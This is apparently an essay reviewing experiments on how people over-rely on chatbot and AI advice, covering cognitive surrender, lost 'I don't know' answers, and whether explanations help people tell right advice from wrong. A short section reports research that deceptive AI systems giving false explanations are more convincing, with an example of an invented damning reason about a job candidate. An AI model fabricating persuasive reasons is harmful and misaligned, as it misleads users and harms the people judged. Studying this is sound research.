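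Since the chatbot was right about half the time, people who had access to it solved about 51% of the problems, five points more than people who worked alone. But their confidence rose by 12 points, more than twice as much as their accuracy, and they were probably overconfident already.

Shaw and Nave count it as cognitive surrender when someone opens the chatbot and adopts its wrong answer. Their three studies and a small extra online sample included 1,372 people. When people opened the chatbot and its answer was wrong, they adopted the answer in 73.2% of cases, rejected it and solved the problem in 19.7%, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong in 7.1%.

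These figures overstate the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of themselves. Schemmer and colleagues' measure excludes cases in which a person's first answer already agrees with the advice, but Shaw and Nave did not record first answers. Their first study still allows a rough estimate. If the chatbot had no effect on problems where people left it closed, the whole 14-point loss came from the 53% of problems where they opened it. People therefore lost about 27 right answers per 100 consultations. They adopted the chatbot's wrong answer about 80 times per 100, so in roughly a third of those cases the chatbot kept them from a right answer. In most of the others, they would probably have been wrong anyway.

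Counting errors has the same problem in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions. Tutors who saw a wrong AI label made the wrong decision 66% of the time, compared with 52% for tutors who saw no label.

Someone who read the chatbot's rationale carefully and found it convincing also counts as having surrendered.

### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

In the second study, all 485 participants could use the chatbot on every problem but one, and about half had only 30 seconds per problem. The time limit cut accuracy on the problem without a chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who opened the chatbot at least twice, the time limit cut accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right, and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong.

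In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, a time limit lowered people's scores by 13.5 points whether a chatbot gave them right answers or they had no chatbot. Hurried people who got right answers still did much better than unhurried people without a chatbot. Shaw and Nave conclude that right answers buffer people against time pressure, but the answers raised scores without reducing the effect of the time limit. Hurried people followed wrong answers about as often as others did (72.3% and 74.6%), but they were less likely to find the right answer when they rejected a wrong one.

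In the third study, about half of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they were better at telling right from wrong answers, not just more suspicious. Their score on *d′*, a measure of this ability, was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 for the control group.

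Shaw and Nave always gave the rewards and the feedback together, so their experiment can't show which one helped. If the feedback helped, the result would be hard to reproduce in jobs where people rarely get any.

Rewards and feedback also didn't remove the harm done by a wrong chatbot, although people who received them reasoned better in general. They solved 45.5% of the problems on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% on the one problem without it, a loss of 19 points. The control group lost 12 points (30.7% compared with 42.4%). The difference between these losses could be chance, because each person had just one problem without the chatbot, but there is no sign that rewards and feedback reduced the loss.

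### Who followed the wrong answers

People who reported more trust in AI opened the chatbot and followed its wrong answers more often. In the first study, each standard deviation of extra trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5. People with higher scores on a two-minute intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers in that study, but scores did not predict how often people followed them in the second. In the pooled data, people who enjoy effortful thinking lost slightly less accuracy when the chatbot was wrong.

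However, Shaw and Nave measured trust after participants had worked on the problems. Someone who relied on the chatbot and felt that it went well might have reported more trust as a result, so the correlation can't show that trust came first.

### The loss of "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether people who don't know an answer still hold back when an AI offers one. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the animal on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. Participants could always leave the answer blank or write "I don't know". The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make something up.

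In the first study (1a), people with no AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about one request in ten, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers (Study 1b) and kept using them in later experiments. In total, 3,132 people took part in five experiments. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

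| Study | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (AI answer always shown) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
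| 4 (AI answer always shown) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 2, participants also rated their confidence in each answer. When no money was at stake, confidence averaged 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it, although those with AI gave about a third as many right answers.

When nothing was at stake, most people seem to have copied the model's answers. At most two of its 18 stored answers matched the researchers' answer key, so someone who copied every answer would expect to score no more than about 11%. People with the AI scored 7% to 11%.

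People who had the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so its answers replaced correct answers as well as blanks. Some of the correct answers it replaced were vague guesses. The answer key accepts "a car" for one character's vehicle, and green, brown or blue for the colour of a turtle. A participant who would have written "a car" lost the point if she copied the AI's "Fiat 500", even though a Fiat 500 is a car.

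### What money did and didn't repair

Having money at stake made people more careful with the AI. In Study 3, they consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without stakes. Across the three studies with stakes, people with the AI scored 5 to 7 percentage points higher when they could win or lose money. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people looked the answers up elsewhere, so it isn't clear how they improved.

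Payments did much less to restore people's willingness to say "I don't know". In Study 2, where the payments were mentioned only at the start, they had no detectable effect on it. In Studies 3 and 4, where the payments were mentioned with every question, people with the AI said "I don't know" about 6 points more often when money was at stake, but still far less often than people without the AI. The payments also didn't significantly lower the confidence of people with the AI, which averaged 74 with stakes and 76 without.

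None of the three studies supported Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that access to an AI would weaken the effect of money on declining. Access to the AI lowered the rate of declining, but money raised it by similar amounts with and without the AI.

Under the payment rule in Study 3, anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing. People without the AI answered 59% of the questions. They got 27% of all questions right and 32% wrong, and lost an average of about 3 cents over six questions. People with the AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost an average of about 36 cents.

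### Was it unreasonable to follow the AI?

Whether it is sensible to follow a source depends on what a person has reason to believe about it at the time. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was usually wrong. But they don't report telling participants that the questions were chosen to make the AI fail, and many participants had probably used chatbots that were usually right. Participants may also have assumed that researchers wouldn't put a broken tool in a survey.

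Participants had few clues that anything was wrong. The stored answers to the pirate ship question were a boar, a crocodile and a wolf. Anyone who saw all three would have known that the model was unreliable, but each participant saw only one, stated without any sign of doubt.

Under the payment rule, a person should answer if she thinks she is more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 2, people who had the AI and had money at stake were 74% confident on average. At that level, a person expects to gain almost 5 cents by answering, so it made sense for her to answer, and her error was believing the answer too strongly.

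This also weakens Marcoccia and colleagues' suggestion that AI may change the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. People could have kept the same threshold but become more confident. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare how often people decline to answer at the same level of confidence, with and without AI.

The people in Shaw and Nave's experiments are harder to defend. A person who hasn't seen a film can't check the colour of a turtle by thinking about it, but anyone can check the price of a pen by adding two numbers. Many people still didn't catch the error. In the first two studies they earned no bonus for being right, so they may have decided that checking wasn't worth the effort. But participants who were offered money and given feedback after every problem still adopted 58% of the wrong answers they saw.

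### Would more accurate systems have the same effect?

These experiments measure what happens when an AI is wrong. To predict the effect of a real system, one also needs to know how often it is wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people solved 71.0% of the problems with a right chatbot and 31.5% with a wrong one. If they behaved the same way at every level of accuracy, a chatbot that was right in a share *p* of cases would give them an accuracy of

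31.5% + 39.5% × *p*

Participants would solve more problems with the chatbot than alone as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, they would solve 69% of the problems, compared with 46% on their own. They would fall short of 95% mainly because they often didn't open the chatbot.

Rejecting advice also becomes riskier as an AI becomes more accurate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right 75% of the time, and people who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

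Current models do much better than Step 3.5 Flash on the film questions. Marcoccia and colleagues print the answers that three of them gave in July 2026. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five of the six right by the researchers' key. Someone who copied either model's answers would also have stopped writing "I don't know", but would have scored 83% instead of about 28%. The third model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, replied that the figurehead on the pirate ship changes from one album to the next, which might have made a reader hesitate.

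But the calculation for the 95% chatbot assumes people wouldn't change their behaviour, and they probably would. If a chatbot were nearly always right, people would have good reason to open it more often and check it less, so each remaining error might mislead more of them. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

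Not every study finds that people follow AI too much. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help failed to adopt right advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and switched to wrong advice in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two best candidate answers on questions where its confidence was low. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and did not fall when it was wrong, although they still adopted wrong answers more often than not. Unlike a single confident answer, two candidates may leave people with a decision to make.

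### Authority or mere availability?

People may have followed these chatbots because they thought the AI knew better than they did, or because using whatever answer was available was easier than thinking or admitting ignorance.

Study 4 by Marcoccia and colleagues is some evidence that the availability of an AI's answer influences people even when they haven't chosen to consult it. The answer appeared with every question, and "I don't know" responses almost disappeared. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people used AI on simple tasks more than they had predicted, with no evidence that it saved them time or effort, so they may use it largely out of habit.

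People with the AI reported confidence of about 75 out of 100, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. If they had written down an answer only because it was there, instead of leaving a blank, they should have known they were guessing. They seem to have believed what they read. They may have done so because they trusted the AI, or because a fluent, specific sentence sounds true whoever wrote it.

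Neither team compared the AI with another source. If people saw the same sentences attributed to a randomly chosen stranger and still stopped writing "I don't know", the mere availability of an answer would explain most of the effect, whereas a return to "I don't know" would point to the AI's authority. Shaw and Nave write that people treat the chatbot's fluent, confident answers as authoritative, but they didn't vary its fluency or apparent expertise. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they didn't test humanlike cues either. Wharton Executive Education's summary (2026) suggests that AI also suppresses people's sense that something doesn't add up, but the experiments didn't measure that sense.

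Labels may also affect how people reason about an AI's answer. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the same AI-written advice almost half a standard deviation higher in quality when it carried an expert label than when it had no label. But they did not have to act on the advice.

### Confidence and self-assessment

In both sets of experiments, people with an AI were more confident, whether or not it was right. Higher confidence still went with better accuracy in Shaw and Nave's third study, where people rated their confidence in each answer, and answers rated 10 points higher had 22% higher odds of being right. But average ratings were about the same whether the chatbot had been set to give right or wrong answers, so people's confidence gave them little warning that the chatbot had misled them.

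In one of the studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people became more accurate when they saw the AI's prediction. When they then saw an explanation as well, they became more confident but no more accurate.

Koch describes two experiments in which 246 and 452 people solved reasoning problems from the law school admission test. In the first, people with a language model scored about 3 points better than a comparison standard, but they overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

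*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports a contrasting result. Its 704 participants predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average they underestimated their scores, by 0.93 questions in the group that had no AI and 0.53 in the group that had only an AI assistant, but the differences between groups could be due to chance. Participants' confidence also distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones about equally well in every group. The two results may be compatible. People can easily mistake a chatbot's contribution for their own when they judge work they did with it, but they may make that mistake less often when they predict their score on a test.

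Evidence from ordinary work is mostly self-reported. In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, knowledge workers reported putting in less cognitive effort when they used generative AI. These reports describe how the work feels, and less effort isn't necessarily worse reasoning. A person who no longer has to format a table also works less hard. People can also misjudge their own AI use, as *The efficiency-gain illusion* reports.

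*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students retained less mathematical knowledge once they had generative AI, and interprets this as cognitive surrender across a population. But the students also spent less time studying. They may have learned less because they practised less, even if they thought carefully about every answer the AI gave them.

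## Do explanations help people tell right advice from wrong?

People who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot adopted 73% of its wrong answers, even though it gave a short rationale with every answer. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that explanations will lead people to accept more right advice and less wrong advice. Explanations should do this if wrong answers usually come with bad reasons, right answers come with sound ones, and people who read a bad reason notice and look at the case again.

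Explanations can raise accuracy without helping people tell right advice from wrong, as in the earlier example of 1,000 items. Researchers therefore have to look at right and wrong advice separately.

### Early results

In early studies, people who saw explanations often made better decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that these improvements had appeared only in tasks where the AI alone did better than both the person alone and the two together. In such tasks, people can improve simply by agreeing with the AI more often, even if they can't tell right advice from wrong.

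Bansal and colleagues therefore chose three sets of problems, including the law school admission questions mentioned earlier, on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. People would gain little by always agreeing with the AI, so to help, explanations had to show them which answers to accept. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations did not add to that gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

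In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues complained that researchers praised "interpretable" models without agreeing on what the word meant. They argued that researchers can't vary interpretability directly, but can vary how many factors a model uses and whether people can see its workings, and then measure what people do. The team measured whether people could predict the model's output, how far they departed from its advice, and whether they noticed its mistakes.

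According to the summary in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people who see how a model reached its prediction could be less likely to notice large errors, because they concentrate on the model's reasoning instead of the case. For example, a hiring manager who studies how her software weighted five factors may not notice that it has read "4 years' experience" as 40.

### Mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues attributed such results to explanations that took too much work to check, so they designed a task in which they could make checking easy. Participants had to find which of a maze's four possible exits the path from the start led to. An AI suggested an exit, and some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved alone in pilot tests. Whenever it was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

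In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong exits in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). In large mazes (50 by 50), people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall. This suggests that the path helped them tell right advice from wrong. The AI was right four times out of five, so people who had only become more reluctant to accept its advice would probably have become less accurate.

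The second study showed people the same path written as a list of directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. In medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong exits with the list than with the highlighted path. Across all sizes, the list was no better than having no explanation. The list and the highlighted path contained the same information, but people had to trace the list through the maze step by step.

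Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the AI's mistakes easier to see. One version showed everything after the illegal step through the wall in blue. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit, but that is a small sample. A more basic limitation is that a system that can mark exactly where its answer fails could correct the answer instead.

In a fourth study, 114 people worked on large mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer. They accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was larger, and the highlighted path helped again.

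These results show that explanations can help people tell right advice from wrong, but the mazes made wrong advice unusually easy to spot. Every wrong answer came with a visible flaw that people could recognise without special knowledge. Participants had also practised with the AI and learned after each practice maze whether their answer was right, so they had a chance to see what a mistake looked like. A language model may give reasons for a wrong answer that contain no flaw an ordinary reader could see.

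### Verifying the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify that the AI's answer is correct. Researchers had more often tried to make models interpretable or to lay out their reasoning, but an explanation can do both without helping anyone verify the answer. If the hiring manager learns that employment gaps counted most against a candidate, she knows more about the software but still doesn't know whether the candidate would do the job well.

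Fok and Weld also argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever explanation the AI gives. In hiring, for example, no explanation can prove to a manager that a candidate would fail probation.

Fok and Weld distinguish two ways to judge reliance on AI advice. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepted advice that was right or rejected advice that was wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if relying on the AI was the sensible policy given what the person could know. A hiring manager who can't verify the software's individual verdicts can expect to do well by the outcome standard only through luck, but she can still do well by the strategy standard if she knows how often the software is right about similar candidates.

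The argument explains why the highlighted path worked and why so many other explanations did not. But an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't let people verify the answer. In the earlier example, the manager learns that the accountant was marked down for having no sales experience, and so can see that the verdict deserves less weight than most. Fok and Weld can reply that such an explanation verifies the answer slightly. If so, verification is a matter of degree, and explanations could help a little with many tasks where nobody can fully check the answer.

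### Meta-analyses

Most reviews that combine many experiments look at overall performance, not at whether people can tell right advice from wrong. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This may be because people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when advice about it is wrong.

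*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites another meta-analysis, in which AI assistance improved people's performance but adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further.

A newer review is more favourable to explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for experiments with generative AI and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The improvement over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

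That last result is weak evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, because accepting an accurate AI's advice more often could also produce it. Vaccaro and colleagues report the link with explanations only for the comparison with people working alone, not for the harder comparison with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. They also call the analysis exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. The agents may also have made mistakes, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

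### Sources and contradictions

Some newer experiments test which parts of an AI's answer help people notice errors. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. The participants looked for sources and became suspicious when the chatbot contradicted itself.

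Kim and colleagues then gave 308 people difficult questions with answers from a fictional language model called Theta. Each answer was either right or wrong and came with supporting details, clickable sources, both or neither. The supporting details served as the explanation, giving grounds for the answer but not necessarily reflecting how a model had reached it.

The supporting details made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Sources made them accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones, though the increase in right ones was smaller than with supporting details. So sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the direction of the results doesn't suggest that the supporting details did. With either feature, people were more confident in their answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

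Sources helped people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), but it isn't clear why, because people clicked on them only 22–28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that the sources may have helped mainly by looking credible, since the researchers had selected ones with accurate information. That could explain why people accepted more right answers, but a credible-looking source should also make a wrong answer more convincing. People may have accepted fewer wrong answers because the minority who clicked found the errors, or because the links reminded others to be careful.

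People also accepted a wrong answer less often when its supporting details contradicted each other than when the details were consistent or when they saw no details. Contradictions are easy to spot without outside knowledge. However, Kim and colleagues used contradictions that had arisen naturally in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so something else about those three questions may have contributed to the effect. Contradictions may also become rarer as models learn to write more consistently, whether or not their answers become more accurate.

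A source can also be a record of the AI's own calculations. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, studied chatbots that analyse how visitors move through a website. Such a chatbot might report that 31.3% of visitors abandoned their purchase, without making clear which visitors it counted. In their system, a user who points at the figure sees that the chatbot selected South African visitors on mobile devices, found that 67.3% put something in their cart and 36% reached the checkout, and subtracted the second percentage from the first.

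Law and colleagues ran two experiments with 90 people each. In the first, all of the chatbot's claims were correct, and people tended to rate them as more accurate when they saw the chatbot's steps than when they saw no explanation. In the second, some claims were wrong, and people rated the wrong ones as less accurate when they saw the steps than when they saw computer code or no explanation. Together, these results seem to show that the steps help people tell right claims from wrong ones, but they come from different people doing different tasks. The first experiment had no wrong claims, so it can't show whether the steps would have made wrong claims more believable too. People also rated the claims without having to act on them.

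### Evidence beside the answer

Warren and colleagues studied what people do when they can check an AI's answer without following a link. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict and its stated certainty. The AI was wrong about half of the claims. Participants could open the AI's two source documents on the same screen, and they chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw neither.

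| Group | Used the AI's verdict when it was right | Used it when it was wrong | Discrimination (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |

The last column is calculated from the group averages. People were fairly good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, but neither explanation made them better at it. The explanations didn't significantly increase acceptance of wrong verdicts either, unlike the supporting details in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

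Warren and colleagues think the documents protected people from being misled. This is plausible, since 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without them. The explanations may have saved people some reading without making their decisions worse. In the groups that saw explanations, 55% and 57% of participants opened every document, compared with 83% in the group that didn't, yet the groups told right verdicts from wrong ones about equally well.

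People still responded to uninformative cues. They used the AI's verdict for 62.6% of claims when its stated certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low, even though the researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was right equally often at both levels. Some participants also treated a document as more credible because it contained statistics, although they couldn't see who had published it.

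The study design probably made people look more careful than they would be at work, because choosing "do more research" took no time or money. A hiring manager who wants more research on a candidate has to do it or pay for it.

### Logic problems and visual puzzles

The strongest result in favour of written explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. It tested them on visual puzzles, where people work out the missing panel in a pattern, and on logical reasoning questions from the law school admission test.

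The study described earlier, in which explanations made people more confident but no more accurate, used the visual puzzles. The researchers then ran larger studies in which each group saw only one kind of support. Each group had 20 people, and each person answered ten problems. The AI got six of the problems right and four wrong.

| Task and support | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
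|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | Between 53.5% and 60.5% |
| Visual puzzles, probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic, prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic, explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic, probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

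On the visual puzzles, the differences between kinds of support could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people who had a language model's explanation found the right answer least often, so there is no sign that the explanations helped them notice errors.

On the logic questions, people with a language model's explanation did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They were also the only group to score above the AI's own 60%. Agreeing with the AI more often can't explain both improvements, because people would then have corrected fewer of its errors. The explanations probably helped people reason about the questions. A person can check each step of a written argument against the question, and may find the right answer by correcting one bad step. A written description of a visual pattern is harder to check against the picture, much like the list of directions through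 the maze.

This interpretation needs support from other experiments. In the logic study, each group had only 80 chances to recover from an error. People who saw a language model's explanation recovered 38 times, compared with 22 for people who saw only the prediction. The paper also reports the same test statistic for recovery and for overall accuracy, which may be a mistake, although its percentages are consistent with one another. The explanations for the two tasks also came from different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 for the logic questions, and the second model may have written better explanations.

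The measure of recovery also combines two abilities, noticing that the AI is wrong and finding the right answer. Someone who notices the error but picks another wrong answer counts as a failure, the same as someone who accepts the AI's answer. The explanations may have helped people solve the problems more than they helped them notice errors. Both abilities are useful to someone taking the test, but a manager who can send a doubtful case to a colleague only needs to notice the error.

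### Used cars

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* separates the two effects more clearly because its participants had only two possible answers. In it, 240 people judged whether the asking price in each of 16 used-car advertisements was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had set the correct answers. An AI advised the participants and was correct on 75% of the cars. Some participants saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications. Half of each group also received written explanations.

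In this experiment, the gains of 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in appropriate reliance mean that people judged more of the prices correctly. Across both groups, people accepted 74.6% of the right advice with explanations and 69.9% without them. They also caught a slightly smaller share of the AI's errors with explanations, as described earlier. These rates give a *d′* of 0.35 with explanations and 0.27 without, a small difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gains probably came from people accepting more advice from an AI that was more accurate than the average participant.

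The car buyers were much worse than the fact-checkers at telling right advice from wrong. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the fact-checkers had documents that could confirm or contradict the verdict. The car buyers had photographs and specifications, which don't show whether a price is fair to someone who doesn't know the market. An explanation that described the car's good condition pointed them to something they could see but gave them no new evidence about its price.

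Showing the separate verdicts had a worse effect. When the verdict from the photographs matched the one from the specifications, people who could see this accepted more of the right advice than those who could not (80.0% compared with 70.8%), but also more of the wrong advice (75.0% compared with 62.5%). The researchers had arranged the advertisements so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the two verdicts matched, so people could not use agreement to judge whether the advice was right. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which might make the same mistake twice.

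When the two verdicts conflicted, seeing the conflict made almost no difference. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result for contradictions, because contradictory statements can't all be true, while both of these verdicts can be. A car can look well kept in photographs and still be overpriced for its mileage, so conflicting verdicts don't necessarily mean the AI has made a mistake. The conflict did not predict errors here, so people were right to give it little weight. Their mistake was to treat agreement between the verdicts as confirmation.

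### When explanations help

Explanations seem most likely to help people tell right advice from wrong when people can check them against something that doesn't depend on the AI, such as the walls of a maze, the text of a logic question or the page behind a link. Checking also has to be much easier than solving the problem. People could check both the highlighted path and the list of directions against the maze, but only the highlighted path was much easier to check than the maze was to solve.

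People also need the knowledge to recognise a flaw and a reason to look for one. Judging used-car prices takes far more outside knowledge than answering logic questions, which takes little. The maze experiment, which offered a 50-cent bonus, suggests that the same explanation can prevent more errors when people have more to gain from using it.

Even reasons that are easy to check help only if they are faulty more often when the answer is wrong than when it is right. Suppose the manager's software is right about 80 of 100 candidates, and she reverses its verdict whenever the CV contradicts one of its stated reasons. If she finds a contradiction in 8 of the 20 wrong verdicts and 4 of the 80 right ones, she corrects eight mistakes and introduces four, which leaves her with 84 correct decisions. Now suppose a separate text generator wrote the reasons and made factual errors in a fifth of cases,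 whether the verdict was right or wrong. She would find a contradiction in 4 wrong verdicts and 16 right ones, and end up with 68 correct decisions, 12 fewer than if she had ignored the reasons.

In the second case, the manager has checked carefully and found real mistakes, but they show only that the text generator is unreliable. She can catch the software's own errors this way only if the explanations are faithful.

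## Can explanations make people defer more than they should?

When software gives reasons for its hiring recommendations, it may seem competent even to a manager who never checks those reasons. She then defers too much if she follows the recommendations more often even though they are no more likely to be right, or even though she has important information that the software lacks.

### Explanations without information

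One way to test whether explanations make people defer too much is to give them a reason that contains no information. The psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues tried this in 1978 at a library copy machine, where a researcher asked to go ahead of other people. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without hearing a reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. If the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a copy machine, 93% agreed.

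Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for their mother, who in the scenario wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw real ones, which described how the app calculated calories and how certain it was. The other ten saw empty ones, such as the statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

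People who saw explanations gave higher ratings on nearly all the questions about trust, and empty explanations raised ratings about as much as real ones. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad that the algorithm recommended, but four people in each of the other groups did. The four who saw empty explanations said they put the algorithm's recommendation ahead of the mother's tastes because they wanted the best result for her.

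With ten people in each group, these differences could be due to chance. One of the supposedly empty explanations also appealed to the algorithm's authority, with the claim that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The group without explanations never saw that claim, so the salad study may show the effect of claiming authority rather than the effect of giving an empty reason.

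*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites some newer evidence for the same effect. In work by Ding and colleagues, citations in chatbots' answers raised trust even when they were random. Eiband and colleagues suggest that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones, as drug trials compare medicines with placebos. Otherwise researchers can't tell whether people responded to an explanation's content or just to having one.

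### False explanations

An explanation can also contain false information. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024), a preprint, reports that such systems can also amplify belief in misinformation.

This may be because an honest system is limited to the reasons that exist, while a deceptive one can invent whatever sounds best. An honest system might tell the manager that candidates with similar CVs have failed probation slightly more often than average. A deceptive one could tell her that the candidate's last employer complained about missed deadlines. The invented reason is more specific and more damning, and she would have to phone the employer to find out that it is false.

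But plausible explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues tested "bogus" explanations, which sound plausible but don't reflect how the AI reached its prediction. Participants had to decide whether a song had been a winner or a loser in the Eurovision Song Contest. They tended to go with their own intuition, and fewer of them followed the AI when they saw a bogus explanation than when they saw none. Most people can form an opinion about a pop song, so the explanation may have given them something to disagree with, whereas someone reading a false claim about a distant event has less to check it against.

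### A fact that the AI lacked

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning leads people to neglect something they know and the AI doesn't. They had 752 people play hiring managers and judge 40 candidates each. A formula used three ratings from 1 to 5 to determine who should be hired. One extra point for education multiplied the odds of hiring by about 2.7, one for experience by 3.3 and one for personality fit by 4.5.

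For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both had the ratings for education and experience and ten past hiring decisions to learn from. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which stood for what a manager might learn from meeting the candidate. The researchers told participants that the AI didn't have this rating. They designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people on the first 20 candidates and less accurate on the other 20.

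For each candidate, participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision but never learned which decisions were correct. A third of them saw one paragraph of the AI's reasoning and a third saw three paragraphs. Instead of reasoning, the rest saw an "AI is thinking" spinner for as long as the single paragraph took to appear.

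| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, same information | Agreed with the AI, person also knew personality fit | Accuracy gained in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| One paragraph | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Three paragraphs | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

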